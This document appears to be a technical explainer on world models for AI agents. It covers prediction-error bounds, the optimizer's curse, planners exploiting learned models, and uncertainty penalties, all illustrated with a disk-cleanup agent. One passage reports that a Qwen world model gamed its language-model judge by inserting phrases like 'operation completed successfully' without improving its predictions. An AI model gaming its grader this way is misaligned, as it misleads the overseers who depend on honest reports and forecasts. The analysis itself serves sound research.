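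Much of what such a model predicts, such as the exact size of the compressed file, is irrelevant to the choice. MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, learned to leave such details out. One network turned the board position into a list of numbers, and a second took those numbers and a move and produced new numbers. The developers trained the system to predict three things from these numbers: the reward for the move, the eventual value of the position, and the moves that a search would favor. They did not require the numbers to describe a board. Planning with this model, MuZero learned to play Go, chess and shogi very well, along with dozens of video games.

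Christopher Grimm and colleagues stated the general principle in 2020 and called it value equivalence. Let *v* be a function that gives the value of each state. Leaving aside immediate rewards, a model P̂ is value equivalent to the real environment P if, for every state and action,

Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

where each sum runs over all the possible next states. The model can be wrong about what will happen as long as it is right about how good it will be on average. A model that forecasts, with certainty, some imaginary state worth 6.4 is value equivalent for compressing the directory.

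Predicting only value causes trouble when the values change. Suppose the company discovers that a delayed billing run is as bad as a deleted one, with a value of −100 instead of −5. The next-state model still gives the delay a probability of 0.05, so compressing is now worth 1.65, and the agent should ask the owner. The value-only model's imaginary state contains no billing run to revalue, so an agent using it needs new training to find this out. The principle can allow for such changes by requiring the equation to hold for several functions *v*. Each additional function rules out more models, and a model that satisfies the equation for every possible function has the true probabilities. An engineer who wants to save effort by predicting only value therefore has to decide beforehand which values anyone might later care about. Similarly, a person reviewing the agent's plan can't tell from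 "6.4" that the risk involves billing.

The third kind of model writes out what the computer would reply. The Qwen team at Alibaba trained two models for this purpose, and the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, defines a language world model as a text generator that takes the history of an interaction and the agent's latest action, and predicts the next thing the agent will observe. The team's instructions to the model include examples such as this one, for a terminal:

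| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Machine | Ubuntu 22.04, 41 GB of free disk space, working directory `/workspace` |
| Action | Copy the code of the Express web framework into `/tmp/express` with `git clone`, then wait three seconds |
| Predicted reply | `Cloning into '/tmp/express'...`, a progress line showing 32,841 of 32,841 objects received, and a new prompt |

The same models cover phones, websites and desktop computers. When an agent taps "Buy Now" in a shopping app, the model writes the checkout page as HTML, which a program can display. When an agent runs a Python script in a programming task, the model predicts the error messages, including out-of-memory errors. To predict an out-of-memory error, the model has to estimate how large the script's tables will be.

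Text forecasts are convenient because people can read them and a single model can cover systems that have no simulator. But they predict only what the agent would see. If the agent deletes a directory, the terminal shows a new prompt whether or not billing needed the files. Even a perfect forecast of that output would omit any disruption to billing, which would appear only in a much longer rollout, where errors have more time to build up.

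### How accurate language world models are

The Qwen Team built its own benchmark to measure accuracy. Agents based on five language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, worked through tasks from nine established benchmarks in real environments, and the team kept 2,170 individual steps. For each step, a world model receives the history and the action and predicts the environment's reply. Another language model, GPT-5.2, then compares the prediction with the real reply and grades it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality (which mostly means completeness without padding). The score is the average of these grades, rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

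The larger of the team's two models scored 58.7, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, which scored 58.3 without this kind of training, and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 57.8. The training made a bigger difference, raising the larger model's score from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller one's from 47.7 to 56.4. All the models compared date from June 2026 or earlier.

Scores varied more between kinds of task than between the best models. The top score was 70.1 for calls to software tools and 68.5 for programming, but only 37.8 for web searches, where prediction requires knowledge of what is on the web. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five dimensions. A score of 58.7 is a grade from a language model judge, not the percentage of predictions that were right. Two other language models tested as judges ranked the world models in nearly the same order but gave higher grades.

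The team also tested whether learning in one kind of environment carries over to others. It took a Qwen model with no earlier training as a world model and gave it reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone. The model's score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 for terminal sessions, from 52.0 to 63.5 for programming, from 20.2 to 32.0 for web searches and from 53.5 to 58.5 for software tools. The team concludes that this training strengthens general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. Some of the gain across environments might instead come from learning what the graders reward, since training and testing used the same five grading dimensions.

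A model could score very well on the benchmark and still be a poor guide for choosing actions such as deleting old directories, because of how the benchmark is graded. The judge requires an exact match for anything that follows from the history, such as the contents of a file that the agent has just written. For things that were already on the machine, such as installed software or older files, it reasonably requires only the right format and a plausible value, since no model could predict them. But whether the disk-space agent should delete a directory depends mostly on whether something on that particular server still reads it, and a plausible guess isn't good enough for that decision.

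The model also learned to exploit its rewards during training, which came from a language model judge that graded its predictions. It inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its grades without improving the predictions. The team then had the judge grade only the predicted reply, requiring an exact match wherever the answer was determined, and based a tenth of the reward on automatic checks that such phrases couldn't influence. If an agent relied on a model that inserted these phrases, the forecasts would tend to show its plans succeeding.

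The clearest benefit of language world models so far is in training other agents. The Qwen Team generated 4,000 simulated office and computer tasks and trained a small agent on them, with the team's larger world model simulating the computer. The agent's score rose from 47.9 to 55.0 on one test of real tasks and from 65.4 to 69.7 on another. When an ordinary Qwen model simulated the computer instead, training left the first score unchanged and raised the second by only 1.3. Better predictions therefore improved training, though the gains depended on giving the world model a detailed description of the machine at the start.

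Forecasts also depend on whose behavior the world model was trained on. *From Word to World*, a 2025 study of language models as world models in text-based environments, found that the models' usefulness to agents depended heavily on how much of the possible behavior the training data covered. Records of careful administrators contain many examples of compressing directories but few of deleting them without asking the owner. A model trained on these records is therefore least reliable at forecasting the effects of reckless actions, which are the ones an agent most needs to predict correctly.

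### Must a capable agent have a model?

Some agents, which engineers call model-free, use a policy that goes directly from the situation to an action without explicitly forecasting anything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior could arise this way, because "the world is its own best model". If he was right, it might be possible to build capable agents without solving the problem of prediction.

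Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that this is impossible when the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The proof also assumes that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained.

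The theorem states that anyone who can see which actions such an agent chooses can work out the environment's probabilities from them. The method uses either-or goals, which the agent can achieve in two ways. Suppose an overnight backup succeeds with probability 0.7 and we want to recover this number from the agent. We give it a goal that it can achieve by writing "A" in a log and then seeing at most *k* of the next 20 backups succeed, or by writing "B" and then seeing more than *k* succeed. We need only the letter, so the agent never has to run the backups.

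When *k* is small, a competent agent writes "B". As we raise *k*, it switches to "A" once "at most *k*" becomes the better bet. The chance of at most 13 successes is 39%, and the chance of at most 14 is 58%, so an agent that makes no mistakes switches at 14, and our estimate is 14/20 = 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 40% could choose wrongly at 13 or 14, where the two bets are fairly close, but not at 12 or 15. It therefore switches at 13, 14 or 15, and our estimate is between 0.65 and 0.75.

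In general, if *p* is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with twenty backups has depth 41, since each backup takes two subgoals and the letter takes one. For a failure rate of 40%, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.13, which is looser than the bound we found by checking the cases. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent that fails often must contain accurate probabilities if it keeps the same failure rate on very long tasks.

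This differs from Savage's method of inferring beliefs from choices. The choices of Binmore's gambler, who feels lucky, also reveal probabilities, but the wrong ones. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds, and an agent with badly wrong probabilities would pick the losing side of too many either-or goals. A variant of their proof instead recovers the agent's own beliefs, assuming that it acts nearly optimally given those beliefs.

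The result depends on the goals having more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without its choices revealing anything about the size of the probabilities. For example, to get the best chance of a successful backup tonight, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is.

The method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents violated the theorem's assumptions because each failed completely at some goals. Even so, the recovered probabilities were close on average, and the error fell with depth at about the rate the formula predicts. Average competence may therefore be enough in practice, at least in an environment this small. Even this environment has 2,000 probabilities (20 states × 5 actions × 20 next states), and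 recovering each one takes a series of questions. A company server has far too many states to recover them all this way.

Rare events are a more serious gap. Suppose an action causes a disaster 1% of the time. The chance of no disaster in 50 attempts is 61%, so even a perfect agent bets on none, and the estimated chance of disaster is zero. It stays at zero until the goals involve at least 69 attempts. Richens and colleagues note that there can be low-probability transitions an agent isn't required to learn. An agent can therefore perform very well on ordinary tasks but contain no usable estimate of how likely an action is to cause the outcome that should rule it out.

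The proof establishes only that the information is in the policy, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show whether the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which the disk-space agent doesn't, since it can't see who needs the directory. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and allows agents that choose partly at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. (An agent that tosses a coin to choose its letter always does at least half as well as the best choice, and its letters reveal nothing.)

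The extension is weaker than it sounds. It covers even an agent that can't tell any two states apart, which Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive". The goals still refer to the true states, so somebody else must check whether the agent has achieved them. Since there is no time limit, the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random until it reaches the right state, and its only real decision is the first letter. If the goals refer instead to what the agent can observe, it may not need to know anything about the underlying world. Most real tasks are closer to this case. For example, an agent told to make the disk-space warning disappear can do so reliably for years without learning who uses the directories.

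Khetarpal and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for partial models, which is closer to how people use agents. The agent needs to be competent only with the actions on its shortlist, and it can do badly on some tasks. But one can recover a model of only those actions. An agent that has always compressed old directories, and does it well, may contain good predictions about the effects of compressing them but none about the effects of deleting them.

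## How prediction errors grow with the horizon

The harm from deleting a directory that billing needs may not appear until the month-end billing run, so the agent can foresee it only with a rollout that reaches that far. The number of steps ahead that a forecast covers is its horizon. Suppose the model predicts the next step correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of at least one mistake in a rollout of 50 steps is

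1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

and it passes one half at 69 steps.

If the model gets the size of a log file slightly wrong, the rest of the rollout may still be useful, but if it wrongly predicts that the billing software can open compressed files, every later step will be based on a false state of the server. The 99% figure comes from tests on real situations and may not hold in situations the model has generated.

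### A bound on the damage

The simulation lemma, a standard result from 2002, puts an upper limit on the error that such mistakes can cause in a forecast of value. It assumes that the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and that later rewards count for less. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ (gamma) is a number below 1 called the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the maximum value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, which the agent gets if it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever.

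The lemma measures the one-step error by total variation distance, the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn the model's forecast into the true one. If the model gives a delayed billing run a probability of 0.05 and the true figure is 0.06, the distance is 0.01. Let *d* be the largest such distance for any state, and let *D* be the largest error in the predicted value of any state. Assume that the model knows the rewards exactly. A forecast of value can then go wrong in two ways. The model sends up to *d* of the probability to the wrong next states, which costs at most *d* times the whole range of values, 1/(1 − γ). It also misjudges the value of the next state, by at most *D*. Both errors lie one step ahead, so γ multiplies each:

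D ≤ γ · d / (1 − γ) + γ · D

With *d* = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this becomes D ≤ 0.99 + 0.99 · D, so *D* is at most 99. A model that misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step might therefore be wrong by as much as 99 out of a possible 100. In general, D ≤ γ · d / (1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this bound counts some errors more than once. It adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so by step 150 it has misplaced 150%, which is more than there is. (Their formulas measure the one-step error on a scale twice as large, on which this model's error is 0.02.)

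They instead keep track of how much of the forecast is still right. One can picture the real server and the model running side by side from the same state, matched so that they take the same step as often as possible. Probabilists call this a coupling. The two runs stay together with a probability of at least 0.99 at each step, so they are still together after *t* steps with a probability of at least 0.99ᵗ. As long as they are together, they earn the same rewards. Once they part, the worst case is that one earns 1 at every step and the other earns nothing, but they can't part a second time. Adding up the steps gives

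D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d))

which is 100 − 50.25 = 49.75 for the same numbers.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. If a server earns 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance of permanent breakdown at each step, the model's estimate of its value is 50.25 instead of 100. If instead the server does have that 1% chance of breaking down and the model predicts none, the agent expects 100 and gets 50.25 on average.

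The bound applies to forecasting the value of one given policy. An agent that uses the model to choose a policy can lose twice as much, or 99.5 out of a possible 100, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the model must misplace no more than about 0.05% of the probability at each step.

These are worst cases over every possible state. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) states the lemma using only the average error over the states and actions that the policy leads to. A model can therefore be badly wrong about deleting directories and still be accurate about a policy that never deletes any. This is less reassuring when a planner compares many policies, because it tends to pick those that the model overrates.

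### Errors that spread and errors that fade

Total variation distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the disk will be 81% full and the model predicts 80% with certainty, the distance is 1, just as it would be if the model had predicted 5%. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one forecast into the other. It is 1 percentage point for the prediction of 80% and 76 percentage points for the prediction of 5%.

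The growth of an error then depends on what the environment does to small differences. Take two situations that are slightly different, and let the same action happen in both. The Lipschitz constant *K* is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between them. At each step of a rollout, the existing error grows by a factor of at most *K*, and the model adds a new one-step error of at most Δ (delta). After *n* steps,

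error ≤ Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound comes to:

| Factor per step (K) | After 5 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.061 | 11.6 |

The error never exceeds 0.1 when the dynamics shrink differences, as a thermostat does with room temperature, but it can grow to more than a thousand times the one-step error when they amplify differences, as the weather does. At five steps, the errors in the three cases are still nearly the same, so a short test may not reveal which kind of environment the model is in.

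Asadi and colleagues prove that *K* can be the smaller of two constants, one for the environment and one for the model. They therefore suggest limiting the model's constant during training. But if the environment stretches differences, a model that can't reproduce the stretching will make larger one-step errors.

Two kinds of error can also increase each other. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies models of networks, such as a group of agents and the tools they call. These models predict both the state of each member and the connections between members. Suppose each kind of error would shrink to 0.9 times its size at each step on its own, but a fifth of each also passes into the other. The paper's formula then gives a joint growth factor of 1.1, so errors that would separately stay below 0.1 can together reach 11.6 after 50 steps.

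Their experiments also show how loose such bounds can be. They simulated seven shapes of network with 50 members each, and estimated how strongly each could amplify errors. The estimates ran from 8.7 for a simple chain to 225 for a fully connected network, where every member connects to every other. Yet after 32 steps, the fully connected network had the lowest median error of the seven and the chain had the highest. An engineer can use a bound like this to see what might go wrong, but not to predict which of two systems will do worse.

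### When the training loss is at fault

Jiang thinks that error accumulation is blamed too much. As a share of the maximum value, the classic bound grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, from 9% when γ is 0.9 (an effective horizon of about 10 steps) to 99% when γ is 0.99 (about 100 steps). According to Jiang, almost no method that learns from single steps can do better in general, and popular model-free methods often do worse when they have to find a good policy. Yet practitioners complain about compounding errors mainly in models. Jiang suggests this may be because the lemma requires a small total variation distance, which the usual training doesn't produce.

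Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model to give a high probability to whatever actually happened, so it learns the true distribution of next states if it has enough data and a flexible enough model. But researchers who predict images or robot movements more often have the model output a single next state, and penalize its squared distance from the true one. Suppose a clean-up is equally likely to leave the disk 40% or 80% full. The single prediction with the lowest squared error is 60%, with an average of 400, compared with 800 for predicting either real outcome. The training has worked as intended, but the disk is never 60% full, so the total variation distance is 1. The rollout then continues from this impossible state. Jiang cites a 2017 finding by Talvitie that models trained on raw pixels easily generate configurations the real system could never produce.

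Squared error does little harm if nearby states have similar values, as Jiang notes they do in standard control problems with linear dynamics. Nearby server states don't always have similar values. A disk that is 98% full is close to one that is 100% full, but only the full disk stops the billing run.

Models that predict rewards instead of states, as MuZero does, can fail in another way. Jiang gives an example in which the first move leads to situation A or situation C with equal probability. Going left earns 1 in A and nothing in C, and going right does the reverse. An agent that checks where it is before choosing always earns 1. Training replays the recorded moves inside the model and penalizes the squared difference between predicted and recorded rewards, but never checks the predicted situations. Even the true model samples A or C at random, so its predicted reward is wrong half the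 time and its average loss is 1/2. A false model that always predicts a situation B, where either direction earns 1/2, has a loss of only 1/4. Training therefore favors the false model, in which checking first is worth nothing, and an agent that planned with such a model would see no point in asking the owner. Chess and Go avoid this problem because each move has only one result.

Language models are first trained in the way the lemma requires, because they learn to assign probabilities to the next piece of text. Later training may undo some of this. The Qwen team rewarded its world models based on a judge's grade of a single predicted reply, so a model can score well by always predicting the most plausible reply, even if a rarer one occurs 5% of the time.

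### Better predictions and worse plans

An agent may not plan better with the model that has the lowest one-step error. LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues published in 2026, turns each camera image into 192 numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt it and compared three versions in TwoRoom, a simulated arena where a dot has to reach a goal and may have to pass through a door. The versions were the original release and two that Singh trained, one before and one after correcting how the program prepared its data. The planner tries sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted end point is closest to the goal.

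The one-step errors below are scaled so that a forecast that nothing moves would score 1. Each goal is a position the dot reached 25 or 100 steps later in a recorded run, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it.

| Version | One-step error | Success, 25-step goal | Success, 100-step goal | Final distance, 100-step goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's first | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 |
| Original release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 |
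| Singh's corrected | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | n/a | 18% | 0% | 111.1 |

Success rose as the error fell for the nearer goals. For the distant goals, the two more accurate versions finished farther from the goal on average than random actions, although they reached some goals and random actions reached none. They mostly traveled too far. When Singh allowed 150 steps instead of 50, the least accurate version's success rate rose to 80%, but the other two versions reached only 14% and 26%.

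Singh suggests that a more accurate model may lead the planner to commit to nearly the largest possible movements, but did not test this. The cause could also be that the two versions that overshoot take in three images at a time, while the third takes in one. The study covers only one task and one planner, with 50 attempts per test and one training run for each version. The gap between 54% and 12% is too large to come from chance in those attempts, but the smaller differences with the nearer goals could.

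Singh's planner looked five predictions ahead, each covering five steps, whether the goal was near or far. Distant goals didn't require longer rollouts, so this isn't a clean case of compounding error either. The study is better evidence that low prediction error doesn't guarantee planning success. Someone who chose by one-step error would have picked a version that reached 20% of the distant goals over one that reached 54%.

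The ranking of predictors by accuracy can also change with the horizon. In *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several predictors that all used LeWorldModel's numerical descriptions of scenes. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel's own predictor had an average error of 0.031 over the first five steps, slightly lower than the 0.037 of a rival adapted from a model called PLDM. Over the first fifteen steps, its average error was 0.185, clearly higher than the rival's 0.132. The same reversal occurred in one of the other three tasks.

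### Ways to limit the growth

The simplest remedy is a shorter rollout. Lobel and Parr also give their bound for a fixed number of steps without discounting. With a one-step error of 0.01, the forecast value can be wrong by up to 10.5 out of 50 over fifty steps, but by only 0.1 out of 5 over five steps, which is about a hundredth as much.

The drawback of a short horizon is that the agent ignores whatever happens after it. Lowering the discount factor has a similar effect, as the disk-space example shows. Suppose any harm to billing comes 30 steps after the clean-up, while the other gains and losses are immediate. With γ = 0.99, the loss of 100 counts as 74, so deleting is worth 5.8 and compressing 6.5. With γ = 0.9, the loss counts as only 4, so deleting is worth 9.3 and compressing 6.6, and the agent deletes the directory. A program can instead stop the rollout early and add an estimate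 of how good the last state is, but then the value of everything after that point depends on the estimate. A safety check with a short horizon also misses any harm that comes later.

The agent can also replan. It carries out the first one or few actions of its plan, observes the real result, and makes a new forecast from there, so its earlier prediction errors don't carry over. Feng and colleagues tested the same model with and without replanning. When the agent carried out a whole 50-step plan without observing the results along the way, it reached the Push-T goal at some point in 38% of attempts. When it replanned every five steps, it did so in 56%. In TwoRoom, the success rate was 55% with either method. These results come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

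Replanning takes time, since the agent has to search again after each observation. In the same study, one search with LeWorldModel over ten predictions took about 1.2 seconds. Replanning also doesn't correct a planner that keeps making the same mistake. Singh's more accurate versions gained little from the extra 100 steps, even though they could replan throughout. Nor can replanning undo an action. If an agent deletes the directory and then looks at the server, its next forecast will start from an accurate description of the server, but the files will already be gone.

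A different approach is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. Feng and colleagues trained a predictor that takes the current situation and a list of planned actions, and outputs all the future states at once. In Push-T, this nearly halved LeWorldModel's average error over fifteen steps, from 0.185 to 0.095, and one search took less than a third of the time. The new predictor's error was still five times as large over fifteen steps as over five, so feedback causes only part of the growth. Without replanning, planning success rose only from 35% to 38% in Push-T, but from 77% to 97% in a task with a simple robot arm. The main configuration makes just ten predictions at a time, so anything longer still requires feeding its output back in.

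Longer time steps reduce the number of predictions needed to cover a given horizon. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) combines two models of the same robot. One predicts a fraction of a second ahead, and the other covers a longer period in a single prediction. One planner uses the longer-range model to find a coarse route to the goal, and the first predicted point on that route becomes a subgoal. Another planner uses the short-range model to work out the detailed movements for reaching the subgoal. Both planners replan as new observations arrive.

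To forecast two seconds ahead, the short-step model makes up to 16 predictions in a row, while the long-step model makes one. The short-step model was more accurate up to 1 second ahead, and the long-step model was more accurate from 1.5 seconds onward. At these longer horizons, the errors accumulated over many short steps outweigh the benefit of their finer detail.

In Push-T, using both models raised success from 84% to 89% for goals 25 steps away and from 17% to 61% for goals 75 steps away. A real robot arm picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 70% of attempts with both models and in none with the short-step model alone. Smaller prediction errors probably explain only part of that result. To lift the cup, the arm first has to move away from its final position, so a planner that only minimizes the distance to the goal gets stuck. Subgoals prevent this even if the predictions are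 no more accurate.

The combined system requires a second model, and its subgoals can lack the detail that precise movements need. Many of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth. Success still declined as the goals became more distant. For an agent on a server, a long step also skips whatever happens in between. A model that jumps a month ahead might correctly predict a healthy disk and a complete set of invoices, but omit the two days when billing was down because someone was restoring its files.

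## Why the best-looking action is usually overrated

An agent that picks the action with the highest forecast introduces an error that none of the forecasts has by itself. Suppose the disk-space agent comes up with a hundred clean-up scripts, each truly worth 2. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning the errors for any one script would average out to zero, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Most estimates will lie between 1 and 3, but the highest of the hundred will be about 4.5 on average. The agent picks that script because of a lucky error, and gets 2 instead of the roughly 4.5 it expected.

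Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. The highest estimate can't be lower than the estimate for the truly best option, and that estimate is right on average. No choice can be worth more than the best option, so

average of the highest estimate ≥ true value of the best option ≥ average true value of the chosen option

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from the same kind of inequality and relates it to overfitting, in which a machine learning model fits chance patterns in its training data.

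The size of the effect depends on how many options the agent compares. In the table below, the scripts are all worth 2 and the agent knows that asking the owner is worth exactly 4.

| Scripts compared | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance that some script looks better than asking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | over 99.9% |

With ten scripts to choose from, the agent usually asks the owner, as it should. With a hundred, it usually runs a script worth half as much as asking, even though its model is the same.

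The curse is weaker when one option clearly stands out. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the gap between neighbors equals the standard deviation of the errors, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.54. If the gap is three times as large, she finds it 98% of the time and the overestimate is only 0.07. (A mistake in their simulation had made the original figures too low, with 0.22 instead of 0.54 for the smaller gap.)

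A wider search can also find better actions. Suppose the scripts' true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking script of ten then appears to be 3.4 above the average script but is really 0.7 above it. The best-looking script of a hundred appears to be 5.6 above average but is really 1.1 above it. The wider search improves the choice a little but makes the forecast much worse, which matters whenever someone uses the forecast to decide whether to act at all.

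The winner's curse can produce large false benefits even when four conditions that often reassure people all hold: the model is accurate and well calibrated, the data come from a randomized trial, the true model belongs to the family considered, and separate parts of the data are used to choose a policy and to evaluate it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this for evaluators who use a model to infer what a new policy would have achieved. A fresh trial of the chosen action would give an unbiased figure, but the agent can't try out a deletion.

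### When a planner searches a learned model

The scripts' errors were independent and similar in size, but a learned model that misjudges one kind of action tends to misjudge its variants in the same direction. A planner that keeps adjusting its plan to get a higher score can therefore move steadily toward plans that the model overrates. Researchers call this model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. Such pairs of policies almost always exist when an agent can vary the probabilities of its actions continuously. If a small change to a policy raises its value in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form such a pair. If no small change to any policy does this, the model and reality rank all policies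 identically, unless one of them rates every policy the same.

A reversal may be too small to matter, as the paper acknowledges. It therefore also asks when a model and reality can disagree about a pair by more than some amount ε on both sides. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a largest one-step error of *d*, they can't do so as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d)]

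If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, a reversal cannot exceed 1 unit over horizons of up to 11 steps. At 100 steps, the limit rises to 49.75 units, the same as Lobel and Parr's bound.

These results show that misleading policies exist, but not that a planner will find them. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often planners find them. In their main experiment, an agent must go through a door to reach another room. The planner uses DINO-WM, a published world model that predicts features of camera images, and searches for a plan with the cross-entropy method. It tries 300 sequences of 25 actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted end points are closest to the goal, draws 300 new sequences resembling those, and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan in a simulator after every round to see whether more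 planning helped.

Planning helped for the first 11 rounds, after which the plan solved 56% of 148 problems. It solved 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The planner had found a working plan at some point for 122 of the problems, but by round 30 it had replaced 64 of those plans with ones that failed.

The cause was a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for every unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both and underestimated how far an action would change the position, so the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal. When Tian and colleagues retrained it on corrected positions, the final plans solved 82% of the problems.

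Tian and colleagues found that the predicted distance to the goal barely distinguished plans that had stopped working from those that still worked. Given one plan of each kind, it would identify the failing one 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The planner had selected both kinds because their predicted outcomes looked good. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success from 39% to 52% in this task but lowered it in two others. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, most of the failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model mispredicted.

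This did not happen everywhere. Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Stopping early and planning again also hides much of the damage. With ten rounds per search and a second plan, the original planner solved 88% of the door problems. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that search in different ways, including one that follows gradients in the model. All of them overestimated their rewards by about 2 units, which the paper attributes to how the value estimates were trained. Combining gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone.

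*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an error may be small on tested examples but much larger for the policies that optimization reaches, so an engineer can't use an ordinary accuracy test to find out which case she is in.

### Shrinking the estimates

The standard statistical correction treats part of every unusually high estimate as luck. It needs a prior, which says what values such actions usually have. Let *m* be the prior's mean and τ (tau) its standard deviation, and let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the estimate's error. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), the corrected value of an action with estimate *V* is

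corrected value = m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) · (V − m)

Suppose clean-up actions are worth 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A script has an estimated value of 9, but the model's errors for it have a standard deviation of 2. The correction therefore keeps only 1/5 of the estimate's distance from the average, which gives 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.2. Compressing has an estimate of only 6.4, but the agent has done it many times, so the error's standard deviation is 0.5. The correction keeps 4/5 of the distance and gives 5.7, so the agent should compress. When all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction doesn't change their order and affects only comparisons with something outside the list, such as asking the owner.

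The corrected value is the average true value of all the actions that would get the same estimate. Picking the highest of many corrected values therefore adds no bias, as long as the prior and the error size are right. Statisticians often estimate the prior from the options themselves. If the estimates for a hundred scripts have a variance of 5 and the errors have a variance of 4, the true values must have a variance of about 1. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar 2007 paper, says the 2007 paper and Smith and Winkler's both use this kind of hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

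The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how large the errors are. If the errors really have a standard deviation of 4, the fraction should be 1/17. A script with an estimate of 10 then has a corrected value of 3.4, but the agent still calculates 4.4 and runs the script instead of asking. The right fraction can also change during the search. In the door task, Tian and colleagues compared predicted and true distances for candidates from the same round. On average, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates was real in round 10, but only 44% in round 20. The right fraction for round 10 would therefore have been almost twice as large as it should be in round 20.

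The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that, in randomized experiments, the best correction for estimating the winner's value accurately can differ from the best one for making the choice that loses as little as possible.

### Penalizing disagreement between models

An engineer who doesn't know the size of the errors can try to measure it for each action. One way is to train several models on the same records, starting from different random settings. Such a group is called an ensemble. Where the records are plentiful, the models should agree, and where they are thin, each model has to guess. The agent then scores an action by

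score = average prediction − λ · disagreement

where λ (lambda) sets how cautious it is. Suppose five models predict 11, 10, 9, 8 and 2 for an untested script. The average is 8 and the standard deviation is 3.2, so with λ = 1 the score is 4.8. If the five predictions for compressing all lie between 6.2 and 6.6, its score is about 6.3, and the agent compresses.

Two methods from 2020 made this approach standard for agents that learn from fixed records. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward at every step. MOReL instead changes the model so that any highly uncertain step leads to a state that the agent can't leave, with a low reward. Both make the planner avoid the regions where it could most easily exploit the model. (A stricter agent would judge each action by the worst prediction, which is 2 for the script.)

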